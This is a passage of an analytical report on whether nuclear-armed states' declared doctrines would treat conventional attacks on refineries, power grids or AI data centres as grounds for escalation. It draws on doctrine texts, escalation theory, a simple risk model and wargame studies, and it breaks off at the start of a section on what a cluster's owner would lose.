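In 2024 Putin loosened Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons. Under the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), Russia reserves the right to use them if conventional aggression "creates a critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The Belfer Center points out that the 2020 version required conventional aggression to put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. A state can presumably face a critical threat to its sovereignty without its existence being in jeopardy, so the new condition is looser, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows by how much.

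A list of more specific conditions follows, one of which covers action against "critically important state or military infrastructure", only if disabling it would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. Attacks on ordinary refineries would not meet this condition. An attack on a power grid would meet it only if the blackout reached nuclear bases or their communications, and an attack on a data centre only if the nuclear forces relied on it.

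Another condition is reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched on a massive scale and have crossed Russia's border. The condition does not specify a target, so a large enough raid could meet it even if every missile was aimed at a data centre. Russian commanders would also have to decide what kind of attack it was before they knew where it would land.

Russia includes attacks on "environmentally hazardous facilities" that could cause "technogenic, ecological or social disasters" among the risks that nuclear deterrence should neutralise. A refinery or chemical plant might well qualify as such a facility, but this passage is in a separate part of the text from the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

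Medvedev blurred this difference in his article of November 2026. He argued that massive non-nuclear air attacks that could lead to man-made, environmental or social catastrophes bring a pre-emptive nuclear strike "into practical consideration", according to TASS's *Medvedev cites grounds for Russia’s preemptive nuclear strike*. He also argued that Russia could strike first if its existence were threatened or it had suffered "unacceptable damage". The 2024 conditions include neither of these. The threat to Russia's existence echoes the 2020 text, and the current text uses "unacceptable damage" only for the harm that Russia must be able to inflict on an enemy. Medvedev also claimed that Russia is sometimes obliged to use nuclear weapons, whereas the principles reserve a right to use them and leave the decision to the president. His article shows how easily an official could stretch the doctrine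 to cover industrial sites after an attack, though it does not change the doctrine itself.

*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), interprets the 2024 revision as an attempt to frighten NATO states out of helping Ukraine. According to the paper, the revision did not make nuclear use in that war more likely, but it was a sign that Russia's conventional forces had weakened. If this is right, Russia has a motive to exaggerate its willingness to use nuclear weapons, and also has fewer other ways to answer a serious attack.

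### Pakistan, India and "economic strangling"

Pakistan has never published a full nuclear doctrine. The best-known account of its thresholds comes from Khalid Kidwai, then the general in charge of the Strategic Plans Division, who spoke to two Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini. They published his remarks in January 2002, during the standoff that followed the attack on India's parliament. Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake, and Kidwai described four ways in which India might bring that about:

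- conquering a large part of Pakistan's territory;
- destroying a large part of its land or air forces;
- "economic strangling", for which the examples were a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus;
- pushing the country into political destabilisation, or creating large-scale subversion inside it.

The economic strangling threshold comes closest to protecting industry. Both examples involve pressure on the entire country, so losing one refinery would not cross it. Destroying Karachi's port and oil terminals might, because ships could no longer deliver much of the country's fuel. A long national blackout might too. Pakistan has no AI cluster important enough for its loss to strangle the economy.

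India has since come near two of the four thresholds. In April 2025 it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement dividing the rivers between the two countries. Pakistan's government said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war and respond with the "complete spectrum of national power", which many observers took as a nuclear hint. But India lacks the dams to hold back the main rivers for long, so the suspension has so far been mostly a threat. Two weeks after suspending the treaty, India attacked Pakistan's air bases, but destroyed far less than a large part of its air force. India was willing to approach these thresholds, but how Pakistan would respond if India crossed one remains untested.

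India's doctrine, which its cabinet summarised in January 2003, is much narrower. India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, though it keeps the option of a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack. On paper, a conventional strike on the Jamnagar refinery, the grid or an Indian data centre could not bring a nuclear response. The promise may not be permanent, since the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in 2019 that what happens in future "depends on the circumstances".

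### China's pledge and the 2004 textbook

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In November 2025 it repeated the promise in a government paper on arms control, with the usual words "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, those words rule out a nuclear reply to any conventional attack or cyberattack, whether the target is a refinery, the Three Gorges dam or the country's largest AI cluster.

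Foreign analysts who doubt the pledge often cite *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a textbook that the Chinese military published in 2004 for officers of its missile force (then called the Second Artillery, now the Rocket Force). A section on "lowering the nuclear deterrence threshold" describes a stronger, nuclear-armed enemy that keeps up heavy conventional air attacks on China's major strategic targets when China has no good way to resist. The situations it covers include threats of conventional attack on nuclear power stations, large dams, and the capital and other political or economic centres. A similar list written today could easily include AI clusters.

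The disagreement is about what China would do after lowering the threshold. If the book means that China would then fire first, it contradicts the pledge. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argues that it describes threats and visible preparations meant to make the enemy stop the bombing. His reading fits the wording better, because the book refers to a threshold for deterrence rather than for use. Even then, an enemy that saw China ready its missiles could not be sure that the preparations were only a signal.

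Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, two political scientists who interviewed Chinese strategists, concluded in 2015 that China was unlikely to abandon its pledge. They also found that some Chinese experts saw a benefit in leaving the United States unsure whether the pledge would hold after conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces. This exception is much narrower than the book's "major strategic targets" and would not cover an ordinary AI cluster.

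The textbook now deserves limited weight. It is more than twenty years old and was never government policy. It was also written for a small missile force that might not have survived a conventional war, and China's arsenal has grown a great deal since. But the Pentagon does not fully trust the pledge either. In its recent annual reports on the Chinese military, it judges that China would probably consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened China's nuclear forces or their command, or one that "approximates the strategic effects of a nuclear strike". Wrecking a cluster would kill few people, so it could meet the second description only if Chinese leaders thought that its loss had left them unable to resist a rival.

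China might also fight a conventional war over a target. Zhou Enlai warned in 1969 that it would do so over its nuclear bases. The pledge is therefore little help in predicting whether an attack on a cluster would stay limited.

### Would a refinery, a power grid or a data centre count?

North Korea's wording is the broadest. Under a law of September 2022, it may use nuclear weapons if a fatal military attack on the state's "important strategic objects" has begun or seems imminent. The law doesn't define these objects, so the leadership could include almost any site it values. In 2021 Britain reserved the right to reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if "emerging technologies" came to have an impact comparable to chemical or biological weapons. That passage concerns technologies that others might use against Britain, and it doesn't give Britain's own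 computers special protection.

| State | Decisive words | One large refinery | National power grid | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | "civilian population or infrastructure" | Unlikely on its own | Yes, if the damage is severe | Possibly, if the loss is "strategic" |
| Russia, 2024 | "critical threat"; infrastructure that nuclear forces need | Very unlikely | If the blackout disrupts nuclear forces | If nuclear forces depend on it |
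| Pakistan, 2002 | "economic strangling" | Unlikely on its own | Possibly | No |
| India, 2003 | Retaliation for nuclear attack; option for biological or chemical attack | No | No | No |
| China, 2025 | "at any time and under any circumstances" | No | No | No, if China keeps the pledge |
| North Korea, 2022 | "important strategic objects" | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

### A class of target excluded in writing

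India and Pakistan have also agreed in writing not to attack each other's nuclear installations. In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The two prime ministers, Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in 1991.

Each state must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations, and from helping anyone else take such action. The agreement covers power and research reactors, plants that make, enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, and other sites that hold nuclear or significant radioactive material. Every 1 January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged secret lists of these sites and their locations. There are no inspections.

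The agreement seems to have held in May 2025, when neither state is known to have deliberately attacked a reactor or an enrichment plant. The doubtful cases are near Sargodha. If an Indian munition struck Kirana Hills by accident, as General Chauhan suspects, India did not breach the agreement, which forbids only action "aimed at" damage. Ladwig reports strikes on entrances to an underground complex, and these are harder to judge. A store of warheads contains nuclear material, so the agreement might cover it, but outsiders don't know whether Pakistan had put the complex on its list. The two governments exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, although India had suspended the water treaty the previous spring and Pakistan had threatened to suspend other agreements between them.

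The 1988 agreement shows that nuclear-armed enemies can rule out preventive attacks on a strategic programme and keep to that rule while bombing each other. Each had installations to lose, and radioactive fallout could have blown back over the attacker's own territory. An attack on a data centre carries no risk of fallout. MAIM also depends on keeping AI projects open to attack, whereas the agreement protects the programmes that each side most wanted to stop.

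### Has any government named AI data centres?

As far as is publicly known, no nuclear-armed state had named AI data centres in a nuclear doctrine or a nuclear threat by December 2026. China's November 2025 paper discusses military AI, but as a subject for international rules.

Russia has come closest to a deterrent statement about data centres in general. In September 2026 it attacked several in Ukraine, and its defence ministry threatened Kyiv with a "digital detox". In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the internet company Yandex, two of which also do AI work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. On 15 October Putin said of attacks on energy sites, data centres and other facilities, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it," and added that Ukraine should have thought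 about the consequences. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) treats this as a warning over the Yandex attacks. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) is more cautious, because he may have meant Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

On either reading, Putin was describing conventional retaliation that had already begun. Five days earlier, Russia had hit a Ukrainian internet provider's data centre in Odesa. In August, his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had promised a "harsh" reaction to attacks on economic infrastructure, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Heavily Respond to Ukraine's Attacks on Economic Infrastructure* (2026). Putin seems to have put data centres in the same category as oil and warehouses. But Russia is years behind the leading AI powers, so its response is a poor guide to what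 the United States or China would do if they lost a cluster that they expected to give them a decisive lead.

Iran has been more specific. On 29 November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened to strike American-owned AI data centres in the Middle East if President Trump resumed military action (IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026)). But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and Rezaei did not name any site on American soil. He also threatened data centres to deter an attack on Iran, whereas no nuclear power has yet threatened to answer an attack on its own AI clusters with nuclear weapons.

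### How far to trust a declared threshold

Governments publish thresholds to discourage attacks, so they have a reason to claim that they would use nuclear weapons sooner than they really would. They also deliberately keep the thresholds vague. Russia's principles include "uncertainty for a potential adversary" about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. An enemy that doesn't know where the threshold is may stay well short of it, and a leader who decides not to respond can deny that anyone crossed it.

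The attack on the Armavir radar came very close to meeting one of Russia's written conditions for nuclear use, but Russia responded with restraint. This suggests that naming a target in such conditions is weak evidence that a state would respond to an attack on it with nuclear weapons, at least when the attacker has none.

Inferring that an unlisted target is safe to strike would be just as risky. The American and Russian texts allow a president to decide that an unlisted site was vital, and China's pledge would matter less to a leader who believed the country's independence was at stake. A state can also respond to an attack with a large conventional war, which none of these documents rules out and which could later become nuclear.

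Several of the broadest thresholds depend on how much harm an attack does, and losing an AI cluster will do more harm as a country's economy and armed forces rely on it more. A government could come to see its clusters as covered by its doctrine without changing the wording, and a rival might not find out until after it had attacked one.

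## How does the value of a target change the risk of escalation?

Most nuclear doctrines let leaders decide after an attack how much the lost site mattered. No government has yet had to make that decision about a major industrial site destroyed by a nuclear-armed rival, so predictions have to rely on theory and on experiments in which people respond to hypothetical attacks.

Escalation means making a conflict more intense or spreading it to new places. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) follows Cold War strategists in treating it as a chain of actions and reactions, in which each side responds to what it thinks the other has just done. When the first target is valuable, at least five mechanisms could add steps to this chain or make each step a bigger escalation.

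### Why a greater loss can bring a stronger response

A government that wants to discourage further attacks often tries to do about as much harm as it has suffered. Thomas Schelling, whom Lin-Greenberg cites on this point, thought retaliation worked best when it was proportionate to the original attack and plainly connected to it. A weaker response might invite more attacks, and a stronger one might provoke a counter-attack. Matching the harm keeps a fight small if the first loss was small, but after an attack on a large refinery it means destroying something of similar value. In March 2026 Iran presented its attack on Israel's largest refinery as retaliation for a strike on Iranian gas facilities the day before. Those two states were already at war. If two nuclear powers at peace had the same exchange, both economies would be under attack within two days, even though neither government had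 done more damage than it had suffered.

The victim also has to guess what the attacker wants, partly from the choice of target. An attack on a border post suggests a local quarrel, but an attack on a main port could be an isolated strike or the start of a campaign to cripple the country, and the victim may not have time to find out which. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) examines this problem for the satellites, radars and communications that armed forces use in both nuclear and conventional war. One side might attack them only to win a conventional battle, but the other might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) had named this danger "misinterpreted warning". China's nuclear alert before the Soviet talks of October 1969 came from a similar mistake.

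A state that expects a loss to weaken it over time has a reason to fight while it still can, because its rival cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its advantage later. The political scientist James Fearon gave this argument its best-known form in 1995. In the summer of 1941, for example, the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which bought most of its oil there and had perhaps two years' supply in store. The embargo destroyed nothing, but each month of waiting left the Japanese navy with less fuel. Japan's leaders decided to attack while the fleet could still sail, though several of them doubted that they could win a long war. Nobody had nuclear weapons then, so the case is better evidence that the motive exists than that it would outweigh the fear of a nuclear reply. The loss of a border post creates no such motive, because the victim will be about as strong next year as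 it is today.

An attack may also make the victim fear for its nuclear force. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992), a study of the military competition between East and West in 1980s Europe, concluded that ordinary land, sea and air operations could create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if there was no accident and neither side wanted a nuclear war. If conventional attacks destroy radars, submarines or command posts that the victim's nuclear forces rely on, its leaders may doubt that they could still retaliate later. They might then disperse their weapons, let junior commanders fire them, or fire first.

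This danger is greatest where nuclear and non-nuclear tasks share sites or systems, which is known as entanglement. A 2019 Pentagon report, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, acknowledged that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could also damage its nuclear command and create "use-or-lose pressures". Acton thinks the problem is growing. American nuclear forces increasingly rely on equipment that also serves conventional operations, and cost-cutting since the Cold War has left them with fewer spares.

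Acton also describes an American version of the fear. The United States plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying some of the enemy's weapons before they are launched. If its warning and communication systems came under attack, its leaders might worry that they would soon lose the chance. Acton does not think such an operation would work against Russia or China, but he points out that political leaders might not know that. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* explains that a government could also mistake computer espionage for an attack on its deterrent, or that malicious software could spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one. These risks do not depend on what a site cost to build, so a relay station worth a few million dollars can matter more to a nuclear commander than a refinery worth billions.

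### Losing an obvious place to stop

The fifth mechanism concerns thresholds. Schelling wrote that crossing one serves to "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity". His favourite example of a limit that enemies can settle on without talking was the one on poison gas. Both sides had gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefields of Europe. A rule that allowed some gas would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom, and they had no way to do so.

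Richard Smoke, who studied escalation in European wars from the eighteenth century to the twentieth, used the word "saliency" for a limit that both sides have noticed. In his account, a state escalates when it crosses such a limit, even with very little force. Sending one soldier over a frontier would count as escalation, but firing a thousand more shells at a trench already under fire would not. The damage an attack does therefore only partly predicts how the enemy will take it. Farrell and Glaser (2018) start from the view that only the damage from a cyberattack should matter, but add that states may see two equally damaging attacks differently because one crosses a more noticeable line.

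In 1965 Herman Kahn published an escalation ladder of 44 steps, from a minor dispute to all-out nuclear war, and marked six thresholds on it. One was the "central sanctuary", the expectation that the superpowers would not attack each other's home territory even while they fought elsewhere. Kahn placed this threshold above the first use of nuclear weapons. Just beyond it he put a demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland, followed by limited attacks on military targets, then on property, and then on people.

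The May 2025 clash only partly fits this ladder. India and Pakistan hit targets deep in each other's home territory, although neither had used a nuclear weapon. Kahn was thinking mainly of nuclear attacks on a homeland, and accurate conventional missiles have since made milder attacks possible. His order of targets still fits the record fairly well, because India widened its range of targets but stayed below "property" in Kahn's sense.

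Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies cyber conflict, adds in slides published by the American research company NSI (2020) that some thresholds are stronger than others and that the range of actions between them can be narrow or wide. The range above "only military targets" is very wide. If a state destroys a rival's main refinery, the next limit everyone would recognise is probably the one against mass killing of civilians or the one against nuclear weapons. Power stations, ports, dams, factories and data centres all lie between the refinery and those limits, and there is no obvious reason to stop at any one of them. A rule such as "nothing worth more than ten billion dollars" would be useless because neither side knows what the other's sites are worth.

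Hitting a valuable target is therefore dangerous partly because it is a new kind of target. An attack on a small power station could remove the same limit on what the two sides attack as an attack on a large one.

### How much risk would the victim accept?

A simple model can show how much difference these mechanisms might make. It uses the idea of "critical risk", which Glenn Snyder applied to international crises in the 1970s. A state's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster it will accept rather than give way, and it is higher when the state has more at stake.

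Suppose that a state has lost a site to an attack and must choose whether to retaliate. It has to consider four quantities.

- *D* is the damage the attack has already done.
- *F* is the future loss that retaliation would prevent, such as further attacks or a lasting loss of power to the rival.
- *A* is the political cost of not replying, at home and abroad.
- *N* is the cost of a nuclear war, which includes everything else the state would lose in one.

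If the state does nothing, it loses *D* + *F* + *A*. If it retaliates, it avoids *F* and *A* unless a nuclear war follows. Call the added risk of that war *r*. The expected loss from retaliating is then *D* + *rN*. Retaliation is the better choice when

*D* + *rN* < *D* + *F* + *A*, or *r* < (*F* + *A*) / *N*.

Let *N* be 1,000. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody can measure the harm from a nuclear war in the same units as the loss of a border post.

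| What the victim lost | *F* | *A* | *F* + *A* | Highest added risk of nuclear war it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A border post | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| An air base | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2% |
| A site that decides its future power | 180 | 20 | 200 | 20% |

If retaliation carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, this state would put up with the loss of the border post but would retaliate for the air base. If the risk were 5%, it would retaliate only for the most valuable site. A government that expects a rival to dominate it for the next fifty years may accept a risk that would be absurd to run over a border post.

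The damage already done appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Suppose the attack on the air base destroyed things worth 50, and retaliation carries a risk of 1%. The total loss is 50 + 20 = 70 from doing nothing and 50 + 10 = 60 from retaliating. If the attack had destroyed things worth only 5, the totals would be 25 and 15. Retaliation is better by the same amount, 10, in both cases because neither choice can undo the first attack.

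Damage therefore matters in the model only through *F* and *A*. It can raise *F* by showing that the attacker is able and willing to do more, and *A* by making the public angrier. This helps explain why a target's price is a poor guide to danger. A refinery that its owner was about to close would burn as spectacularly as a new one, but losing it would add little to *F*. An early-warning radar costs much less than a large refinery, but losing it could make *F* very large.

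Real leaders may find it harder to ignore what they have lost. Lin-Greenberg distinguishes forward-looking reasons for retaliation, such as preventing the next attack, from emotional ones, which concern the wrong already done. He cites experiments in which angry people accepted more risk. A furious government might retaliate even when *r* was above the limit, so the model probably underestimates the response to an attack that killed many people.

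*F* covers only the future loss that retaliation would prevent. Bombing the attacker would not rebuild a refinery, but it might restore the balance between the two states by destroying something comparable, deter another attack, or give the victim something to bargain with. If retaliation would prevent only a share *s* of the future loss, the limit becomes (*sF* + *A*) / *N*. For the most valuable site in the table, the limit is 20% when retaliation prevents the whole loss, 11% when it prevents half, and 2% when it prevents none. A state that could neither recover from its future loss nor inflict a similar one on its rival would have hardly more reason to retaliate than one that had lost an air base. The victim's reason to retaliate therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker has something similar that the victim could destroy.

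Fear for the nuclear force also changes the calculation by attaching a risk of nuclear war to doing nothing, which so far has carried none. Suppose the victim of the attack on the air base suspects that its missile silos are next, and puts the chance of nuclear war at 10% if it waits and 11% if it acts. Waiting has an expected loss of 118 on top of the damage already done: 100 from the risk of nuclear war, and 18 because the state would suffer *F* and *A* in the nine cases out of ten without a nuclear war. Acting has an expected loss of 110, so the state will act. The total risk is then more than five times the 2% limit in the table, but 10 of the 11 percentage points are there whether or not it acts.

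### The attacker's stakes rise too

The attacker faces a similar choice. It will strike when the chance of nuclear war from the whole affair is below *G* / *N*, where *G* is the future loss it hopes to avoid by striking. If the target is a border post, *G* is perhaps 2, and an attacker that saw a 1% risk of nuclear war would not strike. If the attacker believes the target will let its rival dominate it permanently, *G* might be 200, and the attacker would accept a risk of up to 20%.

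*F* and *G* tend to rise together because power is relative. If a site would decide which of two states leads, losing it harms its owner about as much as leaving it intact would harm the rival. The features that make an attack worth considering therefore also make the victim willing to run a high risk in response.

When both sides have such high limits, they may go through several rounds of retaliation. Suppose that each round carries a 5% chance of nuclear war, and that both governments would accept up to 20% each time they choose. Each round is acceptable on its own, but the chance that nuclear war has begun is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, by the end of the fifth round and 40% by the end of the tenth. Neither government ever has a reason to stop, because the risk it has already survived, like past damage, does not affect its next choice. An attacker that foresaw five rounds would not begin,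 because 23% is above its limit, but it would attack if it expected a single, token reply and so a risk of only 5%.

The length of the exchange therefore matters a great deal, and Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, builds it into a more elaborate model. Two states dispute something important to both, though not important enough for either to start a nuclear war on purpose. The danger is that a conventional war between them turns nuclear through an accident, a commander acting without orders, or an attack on command systems. At each moment the war may end in one of these ways, at a rate *n*, or in an ordinary victory, at a rate of α / *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the general pace. The second rate is high when one side is much stronger, as Schram assumes that lopsided wars end quickly. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear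 exchange is

*n* / (*n* + α / *p*(1 − *p*)).

With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for *n*, the risk is 4.8% when the two sides are evenly matched and 1.8% when one has a 90% chance of winning. Schram assumes that *n* is higher when the fighting is close to critical nuclear infrastructure. Doubling *n* to 0.4 raises the risk in the evenly matched war to 9.1%. So the choice of target can raise the actual danger of retaliation as well as the victim's willingness to accept danger.

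Schram concludes that the fear of nuclear war can lead states either to hold back or to act more decisively to end the fight sooner. His examples of decisive action are the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and India's actions in 2019. An attacker who reasoned this way about a valuable site would try to destroy it in one blow and hope to present the victim with a fait accompli. But Schram notes that he has not modelled first strikes whose nuclear risk grows with their size, and a strike on a rival's most important site might well be one of those. His model also leaves out disputes over a state's survival. His argument that states may act quickly is therefore better supported for medium stakes than for the highest ones.

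### What the experiments changed and what they kept the same

Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning on the American public and on military officers. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked whether people respond only to an attack's damage or also to the means an enemy uses. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and gave each a description of one attack on American infrastructure. Schneider's slides for NSI (2018) list nine versions, which combine three means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout).

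Kreps and Schneider reported in Good Authority that when the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported airstrikes in return for a cyberattack, 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. If they divided the sample evenly, about 120 people read each version. At that size, the 13-point gap between the cyberattack and the conventional attack is only just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the 7-point gap between the conventional and the nuclear attack could easily be chance. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later survey project, says the full study, published in 2019, found that people are less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

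This supports Farrell and Glaser's point that equal damage does not always bring an equal response. It does not show whether the value of the target matters, because the target in every version was a power plant. The response to the cyberattack may also have been milder partly because, as the researchers suggest, people could not picture a cyberattack that killed thousands, since none ever had. If so, the gap might shrink after the first such attack. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, reach a compatible conclusion from simulations and surveys: cyber operations can give states in a crisis a way to respond without using military force. A state that damaged a rival's most valuable sites would therefore probably face a milder response if it used software rather than missiles, at least while the public sees the two so differently.

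Lin-Greenberg did vary the target. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to recommend a response to an incident. A fictional state called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The missile, location and political background were the same for every team.

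All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the teams had been inclined to strike anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one member said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. The teams that lost a crew talked mostly about preventing another attack and showing resolve, and two of them wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

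Lin-Greenberg then asked 158 American officers to choose from five responses to a similar incident, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose stronger responses when the aircraft had a pilot, even when the pilot had been rescued unharmed, so the number of deaths explains only part of the difference. The officers seem to have seen an attack on a crewed aircraft as different in kind, as the theory of thresholds would predict.

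The results are weaker evidence about strategic value. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator about $4 million, but the teams that had lost a crew didn't mention money. President Trump reasoned the same way in 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth about $130 million. He stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States replied with a cyberattack. The wargames changed *A* a great deal but left *F* small, since losing one aircraft would barely affect American power the following year. A strike on an industrial site at night might do the opposite, killing few people but doing the country great harm later on. A direct test of strategic value would keep the missile and the death toll the same and vary only the target, for example an army depot or the country's main refinery.

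Expecting a mild response can also encourage attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expect little retaliation. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. A government that saw a rival's data centres as mere machines could also expect little retaliation, and would be wrong if the rival considered them vital to its future.

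In 2023, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported on another wargame, with 580 players, that tested whether the fear of losing nuclear weapons leads teams to use them. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command, and whether its own nuclear command had a similar weakness. Teams that knew of a weakness in their own system did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their own cyber weapon too much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. This counts against the simplest version of Posen's and Acton's warning. But the players faced a flaw that an enemy might exploit, and leaders who had just lost half their radars to missiles could well react differently.

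All of these participants knew that nothing would happen to them, and Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that people may take more risks in a game than in a real crisis. His participants were also planners, whereas a president would have to think about voters, allies and family. The experiments are better evidence of which differences people notice than of how far a government would go.

### Could a high price make both sides more careful?

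Everything so far suggests that strikes on more valuable targets are more dangerous. Many people who study deterrence would object that nuclear powers are most careful when the stakes are highest. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, summarises a view it traces to Robert Jervis, that nuclear war is always possible but unlikely because everyone knows how terrible it would be.

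This is consistent with the model, in which the victim retaliates only if the risk it would accept is greater than the risk that retaliation would create. Both risks may rise with the value of the target. Suppose the victim would accept a 2% risk of nuclear war to retaliate for the air base, and retaliating creates a 1% risk, so it retaliates. Suppose also that it would accept a 20% risk to retaliate for the loss of its most valuable site, but a fitting reply would be so violent that it creates a 30% risk. The victim will then hold back, and the greater loss brings the milder response. Nobody has been able to measure which of the two risks rises faster.

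The victim might also choose a response between doing nothing and striking back with full force. Lin-Greenberg's teams did this even after losing a crew. One recommended hitting a single missile site from outside Katunia's airspace, and another chose aircraft hangars because few people would be in them. A victim that had lost its most valuable site could look for a reply with a lower *r*, though that reply would probably also prevent less of *F*.

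Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) models a trade-off that leaders have faced in real crises, in which using more military power makes a state more likely to prevail but also raises the risk of nuclear war. Powell finds that a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more determined of the two. A state is usually most determined to defend what it values most, so we should expect rivals to leave each other's vital sites alone, as they have done. He also finds that a sharper trade-off makes very violent conflict less likely and minor conflict more likely, which is a mathematical version of the stability-instability paradox.

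A cautious state could bargain instead of retaliating. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* describes how Cold War scholars came to see escalation itself as a kind of bargaining, in which each side tries to show that it cares more. A state that has lost something valuable may be able to recover part of its value by agreement, for example through compensation, a treaty that limits both sides, or a share in whatever the attacker was afraid of losing. If the agreement would recover 150 of the 200 at stake, the victim would retaliate only if the added risk were below 5%. Bargaining can also replace an attack, as it did between the Soviet Union and China in 1969.

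According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), threats of limited conventional success can coerce even a nuclear-armed adversary. One condition is that the challenger can achieve its military purpose by conventional means without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. An attack on a rival's most valuable site might achieve that purpose, but it would cross whatever line has so far protected such sites.

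The bargaining argument also faces Fearon's commitment problem. An agreement is worth something to the victim only if the victim expects the attacker to keep it, and the attacker has just shown that it will use force to stop its rival from becoming too strong. If the victim needed the attacked site to enforce the agreement, it may see little point in signing. Outside mediators and inspections can help, but both are easier to arrange before an attack than in the days after one.

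Most of the evidence for caution concerns that earlier stage. Powell's result, the record of spared targets and the talks of 1969 all suggest that a state may decide not to attack what its rival values most. But an attacker who went ahead would need the victim to be cautious after the loss. By then the victim would know that its rival was willing to run a serious risk of nuclear war, and it might reasonably fear that holding back would invite another attack, which would raise *F* again.

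## What kind of target is a national AI cluster?

A large AI cluster costs more than anything that one nuclear-armed state is known to have destroyed in another. But a victim's response depends more on the future loss it expects than on the cost of the damage, and that future loss varies greatly between data centres.

### Cost against a camp, a radar and an air base

Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates that an AI campus with 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $41 billion. A 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that goes to computing equipment and the rest to property and power supply. Company projects are in the same range. The Emirati company G42 is building the 1 GW first phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western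 firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) puts the cost of that phase at about $30 billion.

Comparing this with earlier targets requires rough prices. Nobody publishes the cost of a militant camp, so $1 million is a guess for a few plain buildings. The $40 million for a mobile air-defence radar is a round figure. The air base figure is the roughly $5 billion the US Air Force expected to spend rebuilding Tyndall, a Florida base that a hurricane wrecked in 2018. The refinery figure is the cost of Nigeria's Dangote plant, one of the world's largest, at about $20 billion.

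| Target | Rough cost | Number that would cost as much as a 1 GW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Militant camp | $1 million | 41,000 |
| Mobile air-defence radar | $40 million | About 1,000 |
| Large air base | $5 billion | About 8 |
| Very large refinery | $20 billion | About 2 |

By this reckoning, one campus costs about as much as all the Pakistani air bases India hit in May 2025, probably seven or eight. The real gap between the damage India did and the loss of a whole campus is much larger than the table suggests, because Pakistan's bases are presumably cheaper than Tyndall and India damaged only some runways and buildings.

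### What the owner would lose

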